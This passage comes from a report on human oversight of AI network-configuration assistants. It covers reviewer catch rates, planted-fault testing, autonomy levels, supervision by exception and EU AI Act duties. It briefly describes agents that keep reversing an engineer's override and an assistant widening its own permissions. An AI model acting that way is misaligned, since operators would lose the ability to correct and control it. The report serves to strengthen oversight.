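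The news reports don't describe the advice, so outsiders can't judge how hard the error was to spot. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) notes that, according to the employee, other security issues also contributed to the incident's severity.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers miss most errors, requiring review may be worse than not requiring it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument about software that courts, police forces and welfare agencies use to help decide people's cases. It surveys 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and compares them with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask.

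According to Green, such policies also cause harm. They can lead an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will have the last word. They give everyone a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the staff member who signs off.

The same thing could happen at the hotel's maintenance company. Suppose a customer worries that the assistant sometimes writes rules that are too broad, and the vendor replies that an engineer approves every change. This reassures the company, so it doesn't pay for reachability tests. The promise of review has then left the network less protected than it would have been if the vendor had admitted that nobody could review the changes properly.

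Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person in charge. He also does not want to hand the decisions to software alone.

The usual reply is that poor results come from poor working conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz and colleagues accept that the research is mixed, but cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. They suggest exposing overseers to system errors in training and asking them to form their own view before they see the system's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, adds that overseers should be able to master the work and see their contribution as meaningful.

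Training that only tells people to be careful does not prevent automation bias, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right. Real expertise does help, as the mammogram experiment shows. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, also found a strong protective effect of more advanced training, but it had only 20 participants. Expertise takes years to build, though, and Bainbridge's argument implies that an assistant that does all the routine work will slowly erode it. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

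The evidence on how to design approval systems is promising but thin. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters anchoring, though people like the system less. They also describe systems that decide clear cases automatically and pass only uncertain ones to a person, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. This would reduce the number of requests, but it would not catch an assistant that is confidently wrong about where the payment servers are. The difference between plans and single commands in Anthropic's figures suggests that the form of the request matters, but nobody has shown that people are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

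A maintenance company could combine several of these ideas with little extra work. For one change in ten, the engineer would write the rule herself before opening the assistant's version, then compare the two. She would keep her skills, form an independent view and occasionally find a difference worth investigating. Nobody seems to have tested this on networks, and it would take some of the time that the company bought the assistant to save.

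On present evidence, Green is right about approval steps as most products now implement them, and his critics have shown only that some improvement is possible. But his conclusion is less discouraging for networks than for courts. A network approver doesn't have to catch everything, because software can calculate whether guests can reach a payment server, and a router can undo a bad rule in ten minutes. No software can prove that a judge released the right defendant. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet for networks, because an operator can test its approvers on a copy of the network without harming anyone. Until it does, it should choose the assistant's permissions and automatic checks as if nobody were going to review the changes.

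## Measuring whether reviewers catch harmful changes

The hotel's maintenance company can easily count the changes its engineer approved. To find out whether her review protects the network, it also needs to know how many of the changes she saw were harmful and what she did with those.

Airport security has a similar problem. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes when a screener looks at a bag, depending on whether it contains a prohibited item and whether the screener decides that it does. An approver can likewise stop a harmful change, let one through, approve a sound change or reject a sound one. Three measures describe her work:

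- Catch rate = harmful changes stopped ÷ all harmful changes she reviewed
- False rejection rate = sound changes rejected ÷ all sound changes she reviewed
- Review time = the minutes she spends on each change, not counting the time it waits in her queue

A change can be harmful without causing an outage, so the hotel's late deny counts too. The reviewer stops a harmful change if she rejects it or corrects the fault before the change goes live.

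The first two measures are only useful together, since an approver who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which people collect clues until the evidence seems sufficient to intervene. How much evidence they require depends partly on how bad they think each kind of mistake would be. A manager who complains about delays can therefore lower an engineer's catch rate without making her less skilled.

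### An invented example with 1,000 changes

In this made-up example, the company reviews 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 (2%) are harmful and 980 are sound. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the harmful changes and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The company could also add an automatic check that catches 80% of the harmful changes before the reviewer sees them and, for simplicity, never blocks a sound one.

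| Arrangement | Harmful changes that go live | Sound changes rejected | Live changes with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves everything | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Careful reviewer | 6 | 49 | 100% |
| Automatic check, then careful reviewer, with unrelated mistakes | 1.2 on average | 49 | 100% |
| Automatic check, then a reviewer who misses everything it missed | 4 | 49 | 100% |

The last column, the figure a company is most likely to advertise, is the same in every row. "100% human-approved" shows that nobody bypassed the approval step. It doesn't measure the catch rate, the false rejection rate or the time anyone spent reading.

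At ten minutes each, the 1,000 reviews take about 167 hours a month. Without the automatic check, she spends about 12 hours for each harmful change she stops. With it, that rises to about 59 hours, because she still reads 984 changes but only four are harmful. The company might reasonably decide to use her review time on the changes that could do the most damage.

The 1.2 in the third row rests on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, 36 people oversaw a coding agent, and the hidden defects all passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but one participant said that when they passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

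The check also makes the remaining faults rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people detected fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and decided more quickly that nothing was there when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. In the invented company, the automatic check cuts the share of harmful changes from 2% to 0.4%. Her catch rate might then fall below 70%. Even if she caught nothing, though, fewer harmful changes would go live than with the careful reviewer alone.

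### Why ordinary records hide the misses

The false rejection rate is fairly easy to estimate. The careful reviewer rejects 63 changes a month, 14 harmful and 49 sound, and a colleague could re-examine all of them.

The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody knows about the harmful changes that she approved and that caused no visible trouble. The less carefully the company looks for damage, the more it will overestimate the rate. Suppose she stopped 14 of 20 harmful changes, and only three of the six she missed led to complaints and a rollback. The company's records would show 14 stopped and three missed, a catch rate of 82% instead of 70%.

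If a second engineer re-examined a random sample of approved changes, they would find far too few harmful ones to measure the catch rate. Only six of the 937 approved changes are harmful, so even an engineer who missed nothing would find about one every three months in a sample of 50 a month. The sample may still reveal a new kind of mistake.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon or bomb, so many airports test them with images of such items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts these pre-recorded images into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then learn whether they spotted the item, feedback they would otherwise seldom get. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), suggests using a similar technique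 to keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI agency (AESIA, 2025) proposes a "forced error" mode in which an AI system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The supplier builds the mode, and the organisation that uses the system runs it before release and during training. In the guide's medical example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and give the correct one. A network test could likewise include the hotel's broad deny rule and require the engineer to name the service guests would lose. The answer would show whether the engineer found the fault or rejected the change on a hunch.

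AESIA limits forced errors to test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real one. The simplest arrangement is a separate session on a copy of the network, but the engineer would know she was being tested. The company could make the test more realistic by generating the faulty change on the copy and showing it on her usual approval screen, among real requests. If she approved it, the change would go to a program that can log in to the copy but has no connection to the live routers.

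Blocking the faulty commands by matching their text would be too weak, because they might go through if the engineer edited one character. She might also type them into a live router herself. The screen should therefore tell her that it was a test as soon as she decides, and the company should run no tests during a real fault.

The choice of faults affects the result as much as the engineer does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference that had not appeared in the pilot. A test made up of nonexistent interfaces and misspelled commands would overstate how well reviewers catch harmful changes. A better test would include a deny rule that covers only one of two paths, a rule that ignores IPv6, or a harmless-looking deletion like the ones at Rogers and Cloudflare. The company should also report the results for high-impact faults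 separately, because catching nine faulty labels doesn't make up for missing one deleted filter.

### How much 30 tests can show

Even if the engineer catches all 30 planted faults, she could still be missing nearly 10% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test runs. At that rate, the invented company would let through about two harmful changes a month.

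If she caught 21 of the 30, her catch rate in the test would be 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. At those rates, the company would expect between three and ten harmful changes a month to get past her. The result would still be useful because it would be enough to reject the idea that she catches nearly everything.

Ten planted faults a month would add only 100 minutes of review, and the company would have 30 results after three months. But if five engineers shared the work, each would need 15 months to reach 30, and by then the assistant and the mistakes it makes may have changed. Pooling the engineers' results would be quicker but could hide that one of them approves everything.

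### When reviewers expect a test

People who know that faults have been planted may look harder than usual. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks, saw their results, and then fixed 51% in the next round. One said a failure had made them think "there might be a trap", so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a company that announced its tests could see the same rise and mistake the higher rate for everyday performance.

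The extra care may not last. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds for network engineers, a planted fault would make them more careful with the next change but do little for the one after that.

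A bad test result is stronger evidence than a good one. An engineer who misses half the planted faults when she expects them will probably do no better on an ordinary night. One who catches most of them may still do worse on an ordinary night, particularly if half the test changes were faulty, because real faults are much rarer. Mixing ten planted faults into 1,000 real changes avoids most of this problem, since only about 3% of the changes she reviews would be harmful.

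The company should tell its engineers that it runs such tests, but not when. Secret tests would damage trust once somebody found out. Punishing engineers for individual misses would encourage them to reject anything unusual, just to be safe. To check for this, the company could include some sound changes that look odd and count how many the engineers reject.

### Reading the everyday indicators

Most operators will not run planted tests every week, but their approval software already records other signs of how reviewers work. The most common is the override rate, the share of the assistant's proposals that people reject or alter. A low rate may mean that the assistant is good or that nobody is checking. According to EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which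 would fit either explanation.

A higher override rate isn't proof of care either. The careful reviewer in the invented example rejects 6.3% of changes and stops 14 harmful ones. Someone who rejected 63 changes at random would have the same rate but would stop only about one harmful change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates and recommends combining them with a close reading of individual cases. The written reasons for rejections are a good place to start, since "blocks the login page" is much more informative than "looks risky".

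Approval time is more useful for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can read 200 rules in four seconds, but a change may stay open for 20 minutes without anyone looking at it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference may be time spent repairing the code. Comparing an engineer's times for simple and complicated changes makes more sense than setting a minimum for everyone, which people could meet by waiting before they click.

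An engineer who never asks for more evidence in hundreds of changes is probably not looking for problems. But counting requests can also mislead, because generic ones like "Please confirm this is safe" find little and invite the assistant to repeat itself. A specific request, such as "Can guests still open the login page?", tests a particular way the change could fail. In 23 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, all of the participants' own checks were generic.

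Confidence is a poor guide to whether a reviewer caught the defect. Participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings.

Rollbacks after approval are the indicator closest to actual harm. They give only a minimum count of the reviewer's misses, since faults like the late deny go unnoticed, but each rollback is worth studying. The company should count rollbacks triggered by the confirmed-commit timer separately from those that followed a customer's complaint, because in the first case a later safeguard worked within minutes.

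### Existing guidance and the gap for networks

ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each override with its reason, set a sampling method and an acceptable error rate, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system. Unlike an ordinary planted fault, this tests whether she can keep to a correct objection under pressure. At the hotel, the engineer might object to the broad deny rule and be told falsely that the login page has moved. She would pass if she checked the address before dropping her objection.

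Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments that measure whether people detect errors and intervene. Organisations may prefer a checklist because it is cheaper. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but an approver with both the button and the training could still miss every harmful change. Experiments need people who know how to design them, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

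None of this guidance was written for network changes, and no published standard or study appears to give a catch rate that network approvers should reach. Wipro, an IT services company that sells network automation, proposes a "Human Override Rate" for network operations and treats frequent disagreement as a sign that the AI agents need retraining. That is reasonable only if the engineers are paying attention. If they approve everything, the rate falls to zero and the agents appear to need no correction. An operator that relies on this rate should first test its engineers with planted faults.

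## Supervising networks that act without approval for each change

So far, the hotel's engineer has approved every change before it took effect. For some kinds of work, many telecom operators want software to detect a problem, choose a remedy and apply it without approval. The engineer would then supervise the software ("on the loop") instead of approving each change ("in the loop"), and she would need different skills and tools.

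### TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5

TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, rates the autonomy of network operations in six levels. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the work into five tasks. Intent is the goal, such as keeping video calls smooth at a stadium. Awareness means noticing what is happening on the network, analysis means working out why, decision means choosing what to do, and execution means doing it.

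| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Shared | System |
| Awareness | People | Shared | Shared | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Shared | Shared | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Shared | System | System |
| Execution | People | Shared | System | System | System | System |

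An assistant that writes a change and waits for approval reaches Level 3 at most, because a person still takes part in the decision. At Level 4, people take part only in setting the goal.

An autonomy level applies to a scenario, which TM Forum defines as one type of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (RAN), the masts and equipment that connect phones. Only Level 5 requires autonomy in every scenario, so an operator can hold a Level 4 rating for one job and do most of the others by hand.

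Sharing in the goal is harder than it looks. The hotel manager wanted to keep guests away from the payment servers, but she never mentioned the login page. An engineer reviewing the rule might notice the omission. At Level 4, nobody reads the rule before it takes effect, so somebody has to write down in advance everything that the system must leave alone.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, specifies its own autonomy levels, building on TM Forum's definition. According to NGMN, 3GPP's levels seem to cover only a single domain, such as the radio network, and to assume that people oversee anything that crosses domains. A focus group at ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecoms agency, collects the industry's work on autonomous networks, though NGMN considers it still at an early stage.

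### How far operators have got

Surveys cover operators' operations as a whole, while each TM Forum validation covers one scenario, so the two give very different impressions. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports on a TM Forum survey, published in March 2026, of 125 respondents at 80 companies. Of the respondents, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

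The number of validations has grown much faster. At TM Forum's conference in Bangkok in November 2026, its chief executive counted 53 Level 4 certifications at 20 operators, up from 15 at six, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). The 20 operators averaged fewer than three certified scenarios each, and Asian operators earned 87% of the certifications. Totals from different dates are hard to compare because TM Forum (2025) also awards certificates for Levels 2 and 3, and its earlier count of 48 included them.

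Accenture, a consultancy that helps operators automate, has published a much lower estimate. According to Fierce Network, Accenture found that 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1 and that only 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. Accenture's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), based on a survey of 250 executives in January and February, reports that one in three expect to reach Level 4 or 5 by 2030. It adds that the same executives would probably be more optimistic now because AI agents have improved so fast. It also places most operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with 79% being at Level 0 or 1.

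Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyses self-assessments that 45 operators made with TM Forum's evaluation tool between 2024 and 2026. Energy efficiency and service assurance (keeping a service at its promised quality) averaged 3.9. Fault management averaged 2.7, and network change management was lowest at 1.9. Bain blames old support systems, equipment from several makers and data that departments don't share. Caution may also contribute, but the scores don't measure its effect.

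All these numbers are rough. TM Forum found its evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level and is revising it, as Fierce Network reports. One remedy is to test live networks. TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership in March with CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, to do this. China Unicom was the first operator to complete such a test commercially and scored 3.8 for fault management in its core network, according to PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026). Operating records showed that 98.3% of the system's diagnoses succeeded. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the company's announcement doesn't cover what the system did after the other 1.7%, which a supervisor would also want to know.

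### What NBN Co's system does by itself

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. According to its supplier, Ericsson (2026), the validation is for service assurance of a single service on the fixed wireless network, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses by radio. The system's main task is to handle atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and causes interference.

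An AI agent turns a goal for the service into tasks, monitors performance and predicts when it will degrade. It then looks for the cause, compares possible remedies and applies one, which it can reverse if necessary. Ericsson writes that all this happens "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". TM Forum's assessors gave the system the top mark in all eight areas they examined, for a score of 4.0.

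The validation doesn't cover NBN Co's other types of operation or the rest of its network. Within the scenario, it also excludes anything outside the standard flow, which Ericsson does not define. That could include a failed rollback, a kind of interference new to the system, or a fault that needs a technician on site. The same announcement later omits the standard-flow qualifier and describes the system as acting "with no human intervention required". Telecoms Tech News (2026) suggests asking any operator making such a claim what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does.

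Ducting is well suited to autonomy because the weather can change before an engineer has read a request, and the system can measure how each adjustment affects customers' speeds and restore the old settings. Success with ducting is weak evidence that a system should be allowed to delete a routing filter without approval, because all three conditions may be absent in that case.

In a second validation, DNB, which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, reached Level 4 for three of the five categories of radio fault that TM Forum assesses. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports the company's figure that these three account for 98% of everyday incidents. At that rate, about 20 of every 1,000 incidents would fall outside the validated categories. Those 20 could include a major outage, since the Rogers outage would have counted as a single incident.

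### The work left for people

Suppose the maintenance company lets its assistant tune the Wi-Fi in all 40 of the chain's hotels without asking. The engineer no longer approves the changes, but she still has four jobs.

She limits the assistant to changing radio channels and signal strength, on only a tenth of a hotel's access points at a time, and never lets it edit access rules. As with other permissions, software outside the assistant should enforce these limits. She also has to rank the company's goals, because they will conflict. NGMN gives the example of performance conflicting with energy efficiency. One agent might turn transmitters down at night to save power while another turns them up to improve coverage.

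The human operator handles the cases where the assistant can't find a cause or its remedy fails. In a larger network, she might also have to resolve conflicting diagnoses, such as when the agent for the radio equipment and the agent for the core attribute a problem to different faults. She gets only the hard cases, and has less recent practice than she used to.

She watches trends. She learns nothing from one channel change, but 60 in a week at one hotel could mean a failing access point or two agents that keep undoing each other's work. No single action would look wrong, so nobody would find either problem by reviewing actions one at a time.

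She also withdraws permission when the assistant does harm, when its supplier replaces the model, or when the network changes so much that past results no longer apply. The company should choose these triggers in advance and make sure that the assistant falls back to recommending changes. It also needs enough people to review those recommendations. According to Fierce Network, China Mobile reports that Level 4 operation has cut its back-office maintenance workforce by more than 30%. An operator that has made such a cut may have too few reviewers to withdraw the permission, even when it should.

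### From recommended to trusted actions

Some products let customers hand over decisions one type of action at a time. Juniper says that Marvis, its AI assistant for office and shop networks, first recommends a repair and shows its evidence, such as a misconfigured switch port. The IT team can authorise the repair and, "as trust builds over time", add that type of repair to a list of trusted actions. Marvis then fixes similar problems by itself "without alerting the IT team". A dashboard records every action, whether a person or Marvis started it.

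Baum and Laux use "on the loop" for a person who can interrupt the system. NGMN uses the term more loosely, for people who play a role only in exceptional circumstances. A team that gets no alert about a trusted action can't interrupt it and can only find it on the dashboard afterwards. If nobody opens the dashboard, the oversight exists in name only. This may be acceptable for a stuck port, but the team should choose it knowingly.

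Juniper lets the IT team decide, based on its own confidence, when an action can run without approval, and names no test that the action has to pass. It would be better for two people to decide, one who answers for the affected service and one engineer who doesn't normally approve these repairs. The engineer who has been approving the recommendations shouldn't decide alone, because she benefits from having fewer requests to answer. The vendor shouldn't decide either, because it wants to show that its product is autonomous. Each such decision approves hundreds of future changes at once, so the company should put it through change control, at the risk level of the worst change it would allow.

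Her approval record is poor evidence, since she may have approved requests without checking them. Kinney (2026), in *The Agentic Network*, reports that Cisco counts confidence scoring and human validation among the foundations of trust in autonomous operations. The company should check both against results before using them to support a promotion. For each past recommendation, it should find out whether there was a real fault, whether the repair fixed it, and whether the repair caused anything else to break in the following week. It could also run the assistant for a few months while engineers make repairs without seeing its advice, then compare the advice with the repairs.

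If the 40 hotels produce 25 port repairs a month, the company has 300 results after a year. If none of the repairs did harm, it can be fairly confident that the rate of harmful repairs is below 1%, though that could still mean about three a year. This is probably fine for a port in a hotel room, but a technician might have given the pool bar's port an unusual setting on purpose to keep the card reader working. An entry on the trusted list should therefore specify both the action and where it is allowed.

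### NGMN's path to autonomy, and its gap

NGMN's August 2026 framework recommends starting in a supervised mode. A system capable of Level 4 first runs as if it were at Level 3, with people overseeing its decisions, or acts on only a small part of the network. It gains responsibility as its results improve, measured by, for example, the accuracy of its decisions, the success rate of its changes and its false alarms. NGMN warns that an agent that keeps learning in service may stop meeting the standard it once met. It also acknowledges that the industry hasn't agreed on how to measure whether an autonomous network is trustworthy.

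The order of these steps is sensible, but giving each agent a single score could repeat Rogers's mistake. An agent that has correctly tuned 10,000 antennas would have an excellent score even if it had never changed a routing filter. Operators should keep a separate score for each type of action, and a good score for one type should not count toward another.

NGMN also compared the work of TM Forum, 3GPP and other bodies with what operators need. It found too little in existing frameworks about how engineers receive escalations from agents, or how they validate, override and adjust an agent's decisions while the agent is running. Standards tend to be written as if a highly autonomous network needs hardly any human involvement. Many of the screens that engineers would need don't exist yet. NGMN warns that without clear guidance, operators might improvise, which could make safety practices inconsistent.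 It presents these as perceived gaps, some of which other bodies may already be closing, and notes that TM Forum has begun to define new roles for staff. Still, NGMN's members are operators that want to reach Level 4, so they have little reason to exaggerate this problem.

When an assistant escalates a problem to an engineer at 3 a.m., a useful message might report that the assistant has moved 14 access points at one hotel to new channels, that guests are still losing their connections, and that it will restore yesterday's settings at 3:20 unless she decides otherwise. The message should also list the changes still in effect, because her first question will be whether the assistant caused the trouble. If it read only "Agent requires attention", she would have to work out everything that had happened that night.

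Overriding an agent that pursues a goal is harder than rejecting a proposal. If an engineer moves an access point back to its old channel, the agent may find that its goal is still unmet and change the channel again two minutes later. The override has to hold until the engineer lifts it, and every other agent that could change the same setting has to respect it.

### The case for supervising by exception

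During a winter storm in January 2026 that left more than a million customers without electricity, T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make about 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to Fierce Network. Approving them at one minute each would have taken 500 hours, or more than two days for ten engineers working without a break. The adjustments would have been useless by then, so requiring approval for each change in this setting amounts to forbidding the changes.

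Delay also does harm in ordinary operation. NGMN lists human oversight of major decisions among the causes of slow fault repair. China Mobile reports that Level 4 operation has cut its average repair time for faults and complaints by 30%. This self-reported figure doesn't separate the effect of dropping approvals from that of better diagnosis.

Supporters can also argue that supervision by exception gets more human judgment out of the same number of people. A control room gets more alarms in a day than its staff can read, according to Telecoms Tech News, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. On this view, approval by people in that position adds delay and little protection. An engineer who looked at five unusual cases a day instead of 200 routine ones could investigate each of them properly.

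### The case for approving each consequential change

Opponents answer that supervision by exception works only if the system recognises exceptions, and an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't escalate. The hotel's late deny rule, for instance, would raise no alarm. Cloudflare's automation carried out the deletion in Miami as an ordinary task, and people had to discover the error from its effects.

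A long record of success is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if all 30,000 of T-Mobile's adjustments had been harmless, the true rate of harm could still be one in 10,000, and that calculation assumes the next adjustment resembles the earlier ones. Software also repeats its mistakes. A tired engineer might enter one bad rule at one hotel, but an assistant that misinterprets "guest network" could enter it at all 40 within a minute.

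People who see only exceptions lose track of the network's normal state. An engineer who approves each change at least learns what has changed. If the assistant has made 300 repairs without notifying her since she last looked, she will start the next emergency with outdated knowledge of the network.

The case for requiring approval is strongest when a change could have effects that nobody can undo. A rollback doesn't retrieve stolen card data or connect an emergency call that failed during an outage. For such changes, a few minutes of delay matter little compared with the possible harm. But approval only protects people if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous change. The argument therefore supports reviewing a small number of changes very carefully rather than requiring approval for all of them.

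### What each side would concede

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. TM Forum's blueprint for Level 4 fault management calls for automatic repair of faults that software can fix remotely, but keeps manual review for certain ones, and it aims to automate 90% of the sub-scenarios. NGMN's fault-handling example lets a person approve or supervise high-risk steps. TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

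Supporters of supervision by exception should therefore be willing to require prior approval for deleting filters that protect the core, for changes that could lock engineers out, and for changes to routes that other companies depend on. They should also require it for any change to the assistant's own limits or its list of trusted actions, because an assistant that can widen its own permissions effectively has no limits.

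People who want approval for consequential changes can still let the assistant, without approval, read measurements, restart a stuck port or tune an antenna within a fixed range. They should also let software restore the last working configuration when a test fails, because waiting for approval would prolong the damage.

The main disagreement is over the changes in between, such as moving traffic between cities during congestion or editing an access list to stop an attack. These can do serious harm, but so can delaying them. One option is for a person to approve limits within which the system can act for a short period. Before a storm, a duty manager could allow antenna changes of up to a few degrees in the affected region for 12 hours, with an automatic halt if dropped calls rise above a set number. She would have time to consider this one decision, but not to review 30,000 separate changes.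 The permission would end after 12 hours unless she renewed it, and she would have to review what the system did before deciding.

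## What laws and formal standards require

The European Union's AI Act describes human oversight in detail, but most assistants that configure networks probably fall outside that part of it. Older network security rules cover many of the companies that use these assistants, and they regulate changes to the network whether a person or an assistant wrote them.

Laws, standards and official advice can describe oversight in almost the same words, so it matters which one a supplier is quoting. An operator that breaks a law can be fined. A standard matters only if the operator has agreed to follow it or a law gives it some effect, and nobody has to follow official advice.

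### What Article 14 would require of a network assistant

For "high-risk" systems, the AI Act divides its heaviest duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If the hotel's assistant were high-risk, the software company that sells it would be the provider and the maintenance company would be the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. For example, the software company might build the reject button and tell the maintenance company to keep a separate connection to each router. The measures must suit the system's risks,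 autonomy and setting. The article also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

They must understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to monitor it and detect anomalies. The hotel's engineer needs to know specific limitations, for example that the supplier tested the assistant on only one manufacturer's routers, or that its predictions get worse when several changes affect the same traffic, as happened in *RoutingBench*. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her much. To detect anomalies, she needs a list of what the assistant has changed and measurements of the traffic afterwards.

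Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laws rarely name this problem, but awareness is an easy requirement to meet. A supplier could argue that a paragraph in the manual and a reminder on the approval screen are enough, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. A mode that deliberately plants faults, like the one Spain's AI agency proposes, would serve the article's purpose much better.

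Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. An engineer can't interpret a confidence score of 95 unless the supplier explains what it measures. Software that calculates which traffic a change would block has existed for years, so a supplier that showed engineers only raw commands would have trouble defending that choice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reject button meets only part of this requirement. To reverse a change, the engineer also needs a saved configuration and a way to reach the router. An override has to last, so an agent that changes a Wi-Fi channel back two minutes after the engineer has moved it would probably not comply. The article covers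 only the system's output, so it doesn't require anyone to undo a change's other effects.

Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Stopping the assistant between two commands can leave guests without the login page, so a button that only halts it would not be enough. The supplier would have to identify safe stopping points and consider whether the stop command can still reach the assistant when the network is broken.

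Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a person on the loop could be enough if she can really intervene.

### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

Even if a supplier provides all these controls, the deployer can still give them to somebody who can't use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

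At the maintenance company, competence would include being able to read an access list and knowing what the hotel's network is for. Training limited to the assistant's screens would not provide it. Authority means that the engineer can reject a change, arguably without asking a manager who wants the work finished by morning.

Article 26 doesn't define "necessary support". It sets no limit on how many changes one person may review and no minimum time for each, so a well-qualified engineer could still receive forty requests at three in the morning. A sensible reading would include enough time and a colleague to call, but this is an interpretation. Article 26 covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, power and knowledge, fairly directly. The other two, attention and good intentions, depend mostly on how the deployer organises the work, and the article expressly leaves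 deployers free to organise their own resources.

Other duties in the article would also affect a network assistant:

- As far as the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. An inventory with the payment servers' old addresses would be a problem here.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.
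- It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.
- An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.

Keeping audit records for six months may not be long enough for networks, because some mistakes, such as an unsaved startup configuration, can go unnoticed for longer. By the time someone investigates, the operator may already have deleted the record they need.

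### The date: 2 December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date will hold even if the standards are late again, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in November, advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

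If a supplier lawfully put a high-risk assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The same rule covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

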